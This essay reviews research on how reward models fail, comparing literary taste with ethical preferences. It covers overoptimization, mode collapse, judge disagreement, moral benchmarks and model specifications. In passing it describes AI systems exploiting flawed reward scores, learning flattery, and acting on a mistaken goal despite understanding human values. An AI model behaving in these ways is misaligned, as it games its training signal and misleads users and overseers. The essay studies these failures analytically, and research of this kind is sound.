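Chakrabarty and colleagues also used the reward model only to select texts, which limits how much harm its errors can do. Picking the best of 20 can make any given text at most 20 times as common. A terrible story that the language model writes once in 10,000 attempts would be picked at most once in 500 selections, even if the reward model gave it the highest score. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so success at selection doesn't show that the reward model would stay reliable if a language model were trained to maximize its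 scores.

Tests of Rajendhran and colleagues' model show why it matters how closely the judge resembles the scorer. Gemini 3 Flash supplied the rewards during training and later judged stories written from similar prompts. Its ratings imply that the trained model would beat Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times as large, in about 68% of comparisons. In a blind evaluation, people clearly preferred the trained model to the version before training but found it about equal to Qwen3.5-27B. The two tests may have used different stories, but we would expect such a gap between Gemini's ratings and people's if training had partly fitted the model to Gemini's taste.

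Developers can also add data to correct weaknesses they find in a reward model, but others may remain. Baldo and colleagues had trained a counseling model on psychologists' preferences, and about 60% of its replies had come to begin with "Okay". They added 15,000 pairs that favored good replies without the bad habits they had found, and trained again from the start. The reward model's accuracy stayed at about 78.5%, and the quality of the counseling again rose and then fell, this time with mostly different bad habits. Letting the reward model see up to three earlier replies in the same conversation didn't prevent the decline either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in earlier work, where repeated retraining on new human feedback slowed overoptimization but helped less each time.

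One method checks for new habits in the model's writing during training. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 drafts together, which lets it detect repetition across them, and can add one penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every new draft against that list. The story model trained this way finished at 60.5 on the benchmark, compared with 54.8 without the penalties, although its reward-model score was lower. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the stories, so some of this gain may reflect its own taste. Two other language models confirmed the method's gain in counseling, but nobody repeated that check for fiction or asked human readers which stories they preferred.

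## Whether reward models fail in the same ways on ethical preferences

Nobody seems to have trained a reward model on fine-grained ethical preferences and then given it all the tests that researchers have run with stories. The closest evidence comes from separate experiments, many of which study language models prompted as judges instead of reward models. Many also use questions on which most people agree, so they are a poor guide to choices between defensible options.

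### Disagreement over everyday dilemmas

Suppose a teacher sees a colleague who is a close friend bullying students, and reporting it would probably end the friendship. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) adapted 100 everyday dilemmas like this one and had three annotators choose an action in each. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.32. When they chose again after reading what might go wrong with each option, it was 0.36. Any two of them agreed on 65% to 69% of the dilemmas.

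The annotators' kappa of 0.36 was higher than those of the lay readers of the AI imitations (0.08 and 0.12) and slightly lower than that of the experts judging prompted AI (0.41). By the ceiling formula, a single score could predict one annotator's choice at most 80% of the time at this level of agreement.

The comparison is rough because three annotators working from the same guidelines can't represent the public, and kappa depends heavily on how close the options are. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), people judged 500 short, clearly worded moral cases with a kappa of 0.755. Agreement therefore varies more within each domain than between the dilemmas and the experts' choices of prose.

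The dilemma study has a control that the experiments with readers lacked. The annotators also marked which option was better for a particular person in each dilemma, such as the bullying friend. Kappa on that question was 0.92, so they had evidently read the dilemmas carefully and understood them, but they disagreed about what was right. A similar check for prose might ask readers which of two passages is sadder before asking which is better.

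The study can't show how stable the annotators' moral views were. They judged each dilemma twice, but they had new information the second time, so a changed answer might mean either that they had reconsidered or that they were inconsistent.

### Accuracy on moral tests

Reward models do well when one option clearly breaks a social norm. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) ran 27 models on social and moral tests and examined five reward models closely. Each pair in the Moral Stories test describes two actions in the same situation, one that follows a norm and one that violates it. The researchers didn't tell the models the norm. The five reward models preferred the acceptable action in 88.0% to 95.1% of pairs. One of them, ArmoRM, scored 89.8%, although it had identified the best of four stories only about half the time.

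Average scores on ETHICS, a collection of questions based on several moral theories, were lower, at 70.3% to 75.1%. The models scored between 83.5% and 97.7% on questions about justice, duty and character, but only 42.1% to 56.1% on the utilitarian questions, where they had to pick the more pleasant of two situations.

That apparent moral blind spot comes largely from the wording of the test. When the researchers changed the prompt to ask for a pleasant situation, accuracy on the standard utilitarian questions rose to between 69% and 79%. On properly matched questions about everyday morality, an explicit instruction raised one model's score from 39.4% to 99.6%. Researchers should check for the same problem in tests of writing, where two papers reported scores 22 points apart for one reward model.

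Models that scored higher on RewardBench, the general benchmark, also tended to do better on the tests of safety and morality, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across 24 models. But 11 of these were language models trained with direct preference optimization, and much of the correlation came from the difference between them and the 13 dedicated reward models. Among the dedicated reward models alone, the correlation was 0.48, which could be due to chance. Eurus-RM-7B had the lowest RewardBench score of the five but did best on Moral Stories.

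General benchmark scores also had almost no correlation (−0.09) with the size of a model's gender bias on a test that varied only the pronoun in a sentence. A developer who chooses a reward model by its general score will therefore probably get one that recognizes clear wrongdoing, but should test separately for less obvious faults.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared coarse judgments with finer ones. They froze each reward model and trained a small classifier to predict labels from its internal state. The coarse version of their test, MRMBench, has two labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless", for each of six qualities. The finer version adds a middle label, such as "minorly harmful".

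The best model with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.6% on the coarse version and 67.0% on the finer one, and the researchers conclude that subtle preferences are harder to capture. Some drop is inevitable because the finer version has three possible answers instead of two. On harmlessness, the same model fell only from 90.9% to 87.3%. Judging by the weakest models' scores, always guessing the most common label would give about 55% on the coarse harmlessness test and 46% on the finer one, so the model kept almost all of its advantage over guessing.

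Recognizing degrees of harm is different from choosing between two acceptable replies. A model could distinguish a recipe for poison from a tasteless joke but be unable to judge whether a woman should tell her father that she has sold the family house. A proper ethical counterpart to WritingPreferenceBench would need pairs of defensible replies to questions like this, labeled by people working independently.

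The everyday dilemmas come closer to this, although the study tested language models, not reward models. Most of its 14 models chose the annotators' majority action in 74% to 81% of the dilemmas. The annotators disagreed often enough that even a perfect predictor would match the majority of three at most about 88% of the time. So the models weren't far from the limit, whereas LLM judges averaged only 53.9% on WritingPreferenceBench.

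However, many of the dilemmas may have been easier than they look. In 64 of the 100, the person described was behaving badly and the annotators preferred an action that went against that person's interests. A model could score well by always choosing the action that went against the wrongdoer, without weighing the competing considerations.

### Agreeing on the verdict but not the reasons

A model can also score highly by making the same choices as people, but for different reasons. Machidon and colleagues took their 500 cases from ETHICS, and three people judged each one. For some types of case, the judges also chose their reasons from a list that included harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority's verdict in 88% to 89% of cases.

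The researchers measured the overlap between two judges' reasons by dividing the number of reasons both selected by the number that at least one selected. If one judge selects harm and respect and the other selects only harm, the overlap is 0.5.

| Reasons compared | Two people | Two frontier models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles that made an action wrong | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
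| Principles used in judging an excuse | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

In one case, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth offers the excuse "No because I stole this car." All three people and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. This difference was typical for excuses. People chose "irrelevant" more often than any other reason (38% of the time), while the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

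The difference could matter in a new case, because a model that rejects excuses for mentioning something bad may accept an irrelevant excuse that mentions nothing bad. The study contains a hint of this. All the people rejected the excuse that someone needn't walk the dog because they had walked it yesterday, but one of the smaller models accepted it.

The paper's title, *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, suggests a wider gap between people and models than the table does. The reasons people gave when judging excuses overlapped with the models' almost as much as with one another's. The evidence for a systematic difference comes from the totals. For example, people selected the principle of promise-keeping most often for excuses, but the models rarely used it. The reasons that people and models give also may not be the real causes of their judgments.

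Similarly, a generative reward model can choose the text readers prefer and still write a poor assessment of it. But the two findings come from different kinds of model, and nobody has compared readers' reasons with a reward model's the way Machidon and colleagues did for moral cases.

### How far written principles settle hard cases

Developers write ethical principles in documents called constitutions or model specifications, then use them in training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for where such documents fail. They used AI to write more than 300,000 requests in which two legitimate values conflict. Twelve leading models answered the requests, and in more than 70,000 cases they differed substantially in which value they favored.

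The researchers then had three language models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. Agreement among the judges, measured by kappa, was 0.42. They sometimes disagreed because the specification supports opposite conclusions. For example, one user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. One judge found the refusal compliant because the specification lets a model push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests. Another found it noncompliant because the specification lets users transform their own material.

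The closest parallel to the limits of a writing rubric is that very different answers can all comply with the specification. Among requests that had sharply divided the OpenAI models, all five answers complied 17.9% of the time. For example, when a user asked how to build tools for self-defense, every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. If both kinds of answer comply, the specification gives no reason to prefer the more helpful one.

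These figures don't show how often ordinary users run into such gaps, because the researchers designed the requests to cause problems. The researchers also didn't ask people which of the complying answers was better, so the study can't measure how much of human preference the specification misses.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary conversations instead. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude and asked five language models whether a response complied with each. For 20 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

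That overstates the disagreement, since one dissenter is enough to break unanimity. If each judge independently found a response compliant 87% of the time, all five would agree in only half of the conversations, even though any two would agree 77% of the time. Some rules also don't obviously apply to most conversations, such as the one requiring a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

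For the five most disputed rules, the researchers told all the judges how to interpret the text, for instance narrowly or in light of its purpose. This generally made the judges more consistent, though they may have agreed on the wrong interpretation.

No study has measured an articulability gap for ethical preferences. Spangher and colleagues covered seven fields, and the closest to ethics was law, where they predicted outcomes such as whether examiners would grant a patent.

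An older study comes close to testing this, and it found that a simple model predicted people's moral choices almost as well as a neural network. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used about 15 million choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should hit when it can't spare everyone. The paper's first model gave each kind of character a value and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It reached an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.833 for the neural network.

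The researchers then looked for dilemmas where the network and the principle-based model disagreed, and added principles to explain the difference, such as putting humans before animals and the young before the old. After four rounds, the principle-based model scored 0.830, compared with 0.833 for the network. Since chance is 0.5, it captured about 99% of the network's improvement over chance (0.330 / 0.333). The comparable estimates for votes on Reddit stories ranged from 57% to 92%.

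These results don't establish that ethics is easier to write down than taste. The network received only 42 facts about each dilemma, such as how many girls or dogs were on each side, so the experiment's designers had already put everything relevant into words. A request for advice about a dying father contains much more that could matter. The researchers also found several of the principles by studying the network's predictions, including that children should bear less blame for crossing illegally when no adult is with them. Many of the people whose choices implied this rule might not have thought to state it.

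Blair and colleagues also adapted their driving dilemmas from the Moral Machine. In their study, discussing people's reasons raised accuracy from 53% to 65%. Eight of the nine participants mentioned minimizing casualties and eight mentioned traffic rules, though one admitted using "vibes" for several hard cases. Small networks trained on each person's choices did better, but they learned from 30 choices, while the conversation covered only six examples. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the participants explained themselves badly.

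### Does ethics have experts?

A 2025 study in *Scientific Reports* by Danica Dillion and colleagues is the nearest ethical counterpart to the comparison of lay and expert readers, but it surveyed only lay people. Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and found the AI's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

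This resembles the lay preference for AI prose, and the explanation could be similar if people find AI advice clearer or more reassuring. But the study didn't have a panel of ethicists judge the advice, so we can't tell whether experts would have preferred Appiah's answers, as the literary experts preferred human passages, or agreed with the public.

It is also less clear who would belong on the panel. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in a 1972 article, "Moral Experts", that moral philosophers have an advantage because they are trained to spot bad arguments, they understand moral concepts, and they have time to think about the questions. Someone who has spent years reading and discussing fiction has similar advantages.

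Studies have given this view limited support. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) found that the order of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust later found that ethics professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat was wrong, but not clearly less likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal. That result bears more on whether ethicists live by their judgments than on whether the judgments are good, just as a critic's inability to write a fine novel doesn't show that the critic can't recognize one.

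Philosophers also agree more about some cases than about the theories behind them. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 63% favored diverting a runaway trolley so that it would kill one person instead of five, and 13% opposed it. But support was split fairly evenly among the three main families of ethical theory. A developer could therefore get more consistent guidance by asking philosophers to judge cases than by asking them which theory to write into a constitution.

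Like the literary experts, ethicists can point to things others can check, such as an inconsistency in an argument or a person whose interests it overlooks. Researchers would need to have ethicists and members of the public judge the same pairs of advice to find out whether ethicists also agree with one another more than the public does.

### Do moral views become more alike?

Language models seem to give more uniform moral answers than people. In the study of 500 cases, two frontier models gave the same verdict 91.2% of the time, compared with 88.1% for two people, and the models' reasons overlapped much more than the people's. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study of Moral Machine dilemmas in which larger models favored the same options as people overall but chose them almost every time, while people were more divided.

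Training against a single score could produce this by turning a modest majority into near-certainty, as it can with stories. However, the comparison is between one model and many people. A group can be divided even if each person in it always follows their own rule, so a model that answers consistently may be no more rigid than an ordinary person.

Neither result shows that preference training caused the uniformity, because neither compares a model before and after it. Work on the effects of training is mixed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used survey answers from different groups of Americans and found that post-training can amplify an imbalance of opinion in the data. Some training sequences also made an existing value preference hard to remove. Amplifying a majority view on ethics is similar to overusing the lighthouse keeper in fiction, a character who was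 more common in models' stories than in their training data.

By contrast, *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) measured how repetitive models' arguments about values were. For most models, arguments on survey questions were about as varied after alignment as before, or only slightly less so. On everyday dilemmas, one model's arguments became slightly more varied. The loss of variety was much smaller than earlier work had found for answers to the same request in general.

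*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how language models represent five moral concerns from a psychological theory, including care and fairness. The models learned to represent all five separately during initial training. Later training changed these representations in ways that differed between model families, but it didn't erase the distinctions between the concerns. A model could keep all five distinctions and still give every user the same advice, just as a model that can produce thousands of names can still call most of its fictional characters Elias.

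### Training against a moral score

No one has run an experiment on ethical preferences like the one in which a story model trained on Reddit votes ended up putting "galactic" in almost every story. To run one, researchers would have to train a language model against a reward model fitted to ethical choices, then ask new people to judge its advice at several points in training.

The nearest experiment is in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which used language models' own assessments to reward their moral arguments. It tested whether a model's verdicts stayed the same when the options were reordered, and whether the model sided with the narrator of an advice post regardless of the merits of the case. Training made the models "decisive but pliable", meaning that they gave firmer verdicts but were still easy to sway. This resembles overoptimization because one sign of good judgment improved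 without better judgment. But the rewards didn't come from human choices, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model exploits errors in a score learned from people.

Some reward models have errors that a language model could exploit. Ghazaryan and Dönmez used five reward models to score two sentences, one that fitted the context but contained a stereotype and one that was irrelevant. Four usually gave the relevant sentence a higher score, but InternLM2-7B scored the irrelevant one higher 56% of the time. A language model trained on InternLM2-7B's scores might learn to avoid stereotypes by changing the subject. However, when the researchers explicitly asked for a continuation of the text, the figure fell to about 13%, so the error depends on how developers use the reward model.

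Shafiei and colleagues found another possible sign that models learn surface cues. They told language models the race and gender of the people in a dilemma, either directly or through a logic puzzle with only one solution. When models had to work out the identity themselves, they were 4.4 percentage points more likely to switch to an option that harmed the person described. The difference remained when the researchers counted only puzzles the models had solved.

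The researchers suggest that safety training taught the models to be careful when they saw an explicit label. That would be similar to a reward model scoring jargon highly because it often accompanies expertise. But solving a puzzle may also change a model's answer in other ways, and three of the 13 models in the main comparison became more favorable to the person instead. The researchers didn't test the models before safety training, which would be the most direct way to check their explanation.

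### The failures compared

The last column rates how closely the evidence from ethics matches the evidence from taste. A weak rating can mean that the failure is milder in ethics or that nobody has tested for it properly.

| Failure | Evidence for taste | Evidence for ethics | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| People disagree | Kappa of 0.08 to 0.12 for lay readers and 0.41 to 0.67 for experts | Kappa of 0.32 to 0.36 on everyday dilemmas and 0.76 on clearer cases | Fairly strong, though the amount varies with the cases |
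| Reward models miss fine distinctions | Numerical reward models averaged 52.7% on WritingPreferenceBench | 88% to 95% on clear norm violations, with no test on pairs of defensible replies | Unknown |
| Good choices come with poor or different reasons | Generative reward models can choose well and explain badly | Language models match 88% to 89% of verdicts but favor different principles | Moderate |
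| Written criteria are incomplete | Criteria captured 57% to 92% of what a model learned about Reddit votes | Principles captured 99% on simple car dilemmas, but specifications can't rank many complying answers | Mixed |
| Experts and the public want different things | The two groups had opposite preferences on prompted AI prose | The public slightly preferred AI advice to an ethicist's, with no expert panel for comparison | Untested |
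| Output becomes alike | 88% of 20,000 stories contained one of 11 words | Models choose more uniformly than people, but their arguments lose little variety in training | Weak |
| The score rises while quality falls | A story model's reward rose while its benchmark score fell | Self-rewarded training made models decisive but easy to sway | Weak |

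## Whether trouble with taste predicts trouble with ethics

The direct evidence on ethics is thin, so anyone who expects reward models to fail there because they fail on stories is also relying on an argument. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers train reward models on pooled choices, for ethical preferences as well as literary ones.
2. Both kinds of preference are contested, depend on context and are partly tacit.
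3. Reward models fail on taste because taste has those features.
4. Therefore reward models will also fail on fine-grained ethical preferences.

This is a reconstruction, and so are the objections and replies below that carry no author's name.

### Are the premises true?

Developers can pool ethical choices, but they also teach ethics through written constitutions. That training may correct a reward model's errors or add to them, so a bad reward model doesn't guarantee a badly behaved assistant.

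People also disagree about ethics. The annotators of everyday dilemmas agreed with one another slightly less than the literary experts did when judging prompted AI prose. It is much less clear that ethical preferences are as tacit as literary ones. Spangher and colleagues say safety requires tacit knowledge, but they base this on the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Saul Kripke, not on their own measurements.

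Their results do show how much fields can differ. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in law, journalism, mathematics and software, compared with 61% to 85% in fiction, humor and peer review. Ethics could resemble law, where officials often have to give reasons, or fiction, where voters don't have to. The figures also leave out private conscience, because the researchers group personal preference with noise.

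The weakest premise is the claim about causes. Disagreement limits how well one score can predict individual choices, but mode collapse can happen even when readers agree completely, if several stories are nearly tied. Overoptimization appears even when a large reward model replaces the human judges, which eliminates both disagreement and missing context. The low scores on WritingPreferenceBench probably had more to do with training data than with the nature of style.

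This weakens the argument as stated but supports its conclusion, because failures caused by the training method should also occur with ethics, however different ethics is from taste.

### Optimizing an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem that shows how this kind of failure can happen. The paper models a world with several qualities that people value and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. In its example, a system recommends content online. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100.

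Suppose the designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement. With starting values chosen for illustration, the result looks like this:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Measured total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because the system increases two neglected qualities, then falls because it keeps increasing them. The loss stops at 14.1 because reducing diversity below zero would free no more attention.

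The theorem covers worlds where the sacrifice can continue. It has these conditions:

- The objective never changes, leaves out at least one quality, and rises with each quality it includes.
- The qualities share a limit, so lowering any one of them always makes room for more of another.
- If the world changes too far in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, for every u.)
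- At least one omitted quality can fall very low.
- The machine keeps going until the measured objective is as high as it can get.

Under these conditions, utility ends up below any given level u, provided the omitted quality can fall far enough. Some measured score is the highest possible while utility stays at u or above. The machine can always beat that score by lowering an omitted quality a little more and using the room to raise a measured one. Any state with a higher measured score must have utility below u.

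A writing rubric fits these conditions fairly well, because it lists its criteria and usually scores one story at a time, which leaves out variety across stories. A reward model fits them less well, because it reads the whole text and may respond to qualities that nobody listed. The penalty for moving away from the reference model also keeps training well short of the limit.

In ethics, the theorem gives reason to expect harm only where the qualities compete. Suppose raters reward advice for being honest and clear but overlook whether it leaves the decision to the user. A firm recommendation often sounds clearer than one that leaves the choice open, so training could gradually produce advice that leaves less of the decision to the user.

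Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies can work. One is to keep the omitted qualities fixed at their starting levels. The other is to revise the objective regularly so that it includes whatever people currently care about most, relative to the resources it requires. The second remedy works only if the machine changes the world slowly and sacrifices nothing without a gain elsewhere. If the machine might make sacrifices that gain nothing, only switching it off immediately guarantees no loss. The growing list of penalties that Baldo and colleagues used for their story model is a rough version of the second remedy, and it depends on someone noticing what has been lost.

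An objective can also go wrong by including a small reward for something that is only a means to the goal. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the final goal earns a large reward, M, but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the designers mistakenly give a reward of M/20 for an intermediate step, the agent does best by staying at that step, because a steady M/20 adds up to more than an occasional M. Raters could make a similar mistake about taste or ethics by rewarding suspense, which is a means to a satisfying ending, or a user's trust, which is a means to helping that user. The model may then learn to produce suspense or trust for its own sake.

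### A future without boredom

In *Value is Fragile*, an influential essay on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argues that the loss of a single value could ruin the future. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value except boredom and spends the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again". In *In Praise of Boredom*, he ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the most important human qualities. On this view, the desire for novelty matters well beyond literary taste.

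Mode collapse works in much the same way. Yudkowsky argues that most possible optimizers would explore for a while and then keep using the best option they had found. Reward training can also settle on one story that scores slightly higher than the others. In both cases, the objective doesn't reward doing something different the next time.

Yudkowsky's imagined mind, though, doesn't value novelty at all. The people who rate stories do get bored, but comparing two texts doesn't record their boredom. Developers can also notice the repetition and change the training or the prompt, whereas in Yudkowsky's future nobody is left who wants to. Mode collapse therefore strongly supports the claim that leaving out one value can lead to repetition, but it is poor evidence that this would ruin the future.

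Yudkowsky considers the objection that any successful mind would need boredom, since endless repetition prevents learning. He replies that a mind can explore just enough to find a good option and then stop, while people want some novelty for its own sake. A commenter on the essay argues that one objective can shape the whole future only if a single system gains an overwhelming advantage over everything else. That objection applies less to the ordinary case, where one company trains one model, because the company controls the objective.

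In another of Yudkowsky's examples, closer to everyday ethics, a mind values the feeling of having helped a friend but doesn't care whether it actually helped. A reward model trained on users' ratings has a similar weakness, because users can usually report only whether advice felt helpful when they read it.

### Does agreement make ethics easier?

Ethics has a core of agreement that taste seems to lack. Hanson (2018) observes in *Moral Realism, Aesthetic Realism, and the Asymmetry Claim* that most people accept that keeping promises counts in favor of an action and that lying and stealing count against it. Philosophers have found hardly any plausible principles of this kind for beauty. Reward models appear to have learned much of this moral core, since they usually score the acceptable action higher when the alternative breaks a clear norm.

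The core doesn't settle most fine-grained cases, because its principles often conflict. Everyone might agree that honesty and kindness both matter and still disagree about whether a woman should tell her dying father that she has sold the family house. Hanson calls principles like these contributory, meaning that they count toward a verdict without deciding it.

Agreement is more useful for limiting the damage. A developer can forbid a model to help with forgery, whatever score the reward model gives. Bans work less well for style. For example, models that had to avoid their favorite character names settled on new favorites. An effective ban stops a value omitted from the reward from falling very low, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem no longer guarantees disaster. But the ban protects only the values that someone thought to include in it.

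### Can argument settle moral questions better than questions of taste?

Philosophers have long doubted that anyone can learn what is beautiful from other people's opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) describes two examples. Kant wrote that a hundred people praising a poem can't make someone who dislikes it agree, and he denied that any rule could prove its beauty. Richard Wollheim later held that aesthetic judgments, unlike moral ones, must be based on first-hand experience. If Wollheim is right, people can make moral judgments from descriptions, so written principles and arguments might teach a model more about ethics than about fiction.

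Hanson accepts that people seem to use principles more in moral than in aesthetic judgment, but offers a simpler explanation of why descriptions of beautiful things aren't enough to judge their beauty. In both domains, a judge needs access to the features that matter. A description of a building doesn't show what it looks like, while a photograph often does. A photograph of one person tripping another is a poor basis for a moral judgment because it doesn't show whether the trip was deliberate.

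When a rater compares two short stories, the rater and the reward model both have the full text, but a rater comparing two replies about the dying father has only a few lines about the family. His dread of bad news may be missing from the request, as may the fact that his daughter has already decided to stay silent and wants reassurance. Hidden context could therefore be a bigger problem for ethics than for fiction, even if moral reasons are easier to state.

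Many philosophers are also wary of moral testimony. *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs* lists Alison Hills, Sarah McGrath and several others among the skeptics. *My Delicate Taste* (Fileva 2023) points out that such skepticism is at least as common in ethics as in aesthetics. It also notes that Julia Driver defends the opposite of Wollheim's view, accepting aesthetic testimony but rejecting moral testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that understanding may link the two debates, since many writers think a good moral judgment requires grasping the reasons for it.

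A preference pair closely resembles what these philosophers call pure testimony, a verdict without reasons. They weren't writing about reward models, so applying their views to training data is an extrapolation. But if moral judgment requires understanding, a reward model trained only on verdicts could match people's choices in familiar cases and make serious mistakes in new ones. Adding explanations to the data would help only if they gave the real reasons for the choices.

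Fileva thinks we can sometimes defer to others about art. In a novel by Rebecca West, a music teacher believes that her pupil is a brilliant violinist, until a famous teacher hears the girl play and dismisses her. Fileva argues that the first teacher can reasonably defer to the expert, but would have no good reason to trust a randomly chosen listener. This suggests that, at least for art, developers should care more about who their raters are than how many they have. The advice is harder to follow for ethics, because people disagree about who the better judges are.

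### Is sameness a fault in ethics?

A model that gives everyone the same story has failed, because stories should be original, but it may be right to give everyone the same moral answer. Consistency is often a virtue in moral conduct. For example, we expect a fair judge to treat similar cases alike.

This defense works only if the cases are similar. If a modest majority of raters prefer the reply that tells the woman to speak to her father, training can make the model recommend it almost every time. Two women who send the same request would then get the same advice, even if one father wants the truth and the other would be devastated by it. The model would also make a question that divides people look nearly settled.

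Having one consistent judge is also different from having the same judge hear every case in a country. If millions of people take their dilemmas to one model, they may hear fewer of the disagreements that lead people to reconsider. This homogenization would matter even if each piece of advice were defensible.

### Do moral preferences wear out?

A reward model for ethics might stay accurate for longer than one for taste. Readers tire of a literary trick when they see it repeatedly, but keeping a promise is worth as much the hundredth time as the first.

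That seems right for conduct but less so for the language of care. If an assistant begins every reply to bad news with the same tender sentence, users will soon find it insincere. Moral opinion also changes for reasons other than boredom. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay says that people inherit conflicting values and discover the conflicts as they reflect and as their circumstances change. A reward model trained on one year's choices wouldn't go through that process.

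In an informal note on taste, anruigu (2026) imagines a meme judge that learns alongside a meme generator until both favor nonsense that people don't find funny. The suggested remedy is to keep collecting human labels and retrain on them regularly. New labels should help in ethics too, but less so if raters have already adopted the model's opinions.

### Is the reward signal at fault?

Alternatively, language models may already have learned a good deal about taste that the usual training fails to bring out. Experts preferred the prose of models fine-tuned on admired authors' books, although that fine-tuning used no reward model. GPT-4o can't have learned everything it needed about dialogue, pacing and irony from a handful of books, so it had probably learned much of this before fine-tuning.

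The experiment doesn't prove this, because the books also supplied new information about each author's voice. And a poor reward signal may not be the only thing that makes ordinary AI prose worse, since training on example answers can also reduce variety.

If the same is true of ethics, models might learn to give better advice from good examples than from scores on their drafts. Their training data includes many arguments, advice columns and novels about difficult families. A model trained to imitate a thoughtful adviser also has no learned score to exploit. Trouble with taste would then predict trouble with ethics wherever developers rely on the same reward signal, but training on good examples might help with both.

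Choosing whom to imitate would be hard. The authors in the experiment had earned their reputations over years with readers, editors and critics. There is no comparable list of people who give good private advice, partly because outsiders rarely learn how the advice turned out. A model could also copy a wise person's manner without their judgment, and users might find that harder to notice than a poor imitation of Hemingway.

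### Knowing what people value and acting on it

A model that understands people's values may still not act on them. Reward training reinforces whatever raises the score, so a model's understanding affects its output only when it helps raise the score. For example, a model might be able to explain why readers are tired of stories about lighthouse keepers and still write one.

Yudkowsky argues more generally that even a very intelligent machine might not correct a mistaken goal, because it would use that goal to decide whether the correction was worthwhile. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could learn everything about human happiness and still have no reason to promote it.

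The same gap can occur in RLHF. If the reward model gives flattering responses higher scores, training will encourage flattery even if the language model could have explained what was wrong with it.

This limits what we can learn from tests of moral knowledge. A language model that picks the same option as most annotators has shown that it can predict or state their verdict, but it might still give different advice to an insistent user who wants to hear the opposite. Developers could use the model's knowledge by having it criticize its own drafts, but the criticism would then become another score with its own errors.

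### The cost of being wrong

A mistake about art usually does little harm. Someone who gets a dull story from an AI system can discard it and ask for another. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, compares art appreciation to a game. People try to reach correct judgments but want to get there by their own efforts, so deferring to an expert is like taking a taxi to the finish line of a marathon. LSE's *Art Is a Game* states, "Correct judgements are the goal, but not the purpose, of art appreciation."

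Moral advice often affects people outside the conversation, who can't discard it. Small biases can also be very hard to see, because each reply might look reasonable on its own. Suppose a model tells sons to give up work to care for a sick parent in 50% of difficult cases, and daughters in 52%. Across a million such requests from daughters, about 20,000 more women would get this advice than if the model treated them like sons. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 9,800 separate cases involving sons and another 9,800 involving daughters.

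The repetition of lighthouse keepers was similarly hidden, because someone who asks for a single story can't see how often the same character appears in other people's. Hamilton and Mimno could find the repetition by counting words, but someone would first have to suspect the bias in advice about sick parents, then compare the replies to sons and daughters to find it.

The greater harm from a failure in ethics doesn't make it more likely, but it does mean developers should accept less risk. If a training method has a 20% chance of making stories worse, it may be worth trying and asking readers what they think. If it has the same chance of making a model give biased advice to millions of people, developers should test it on ethical choices before they release the model.
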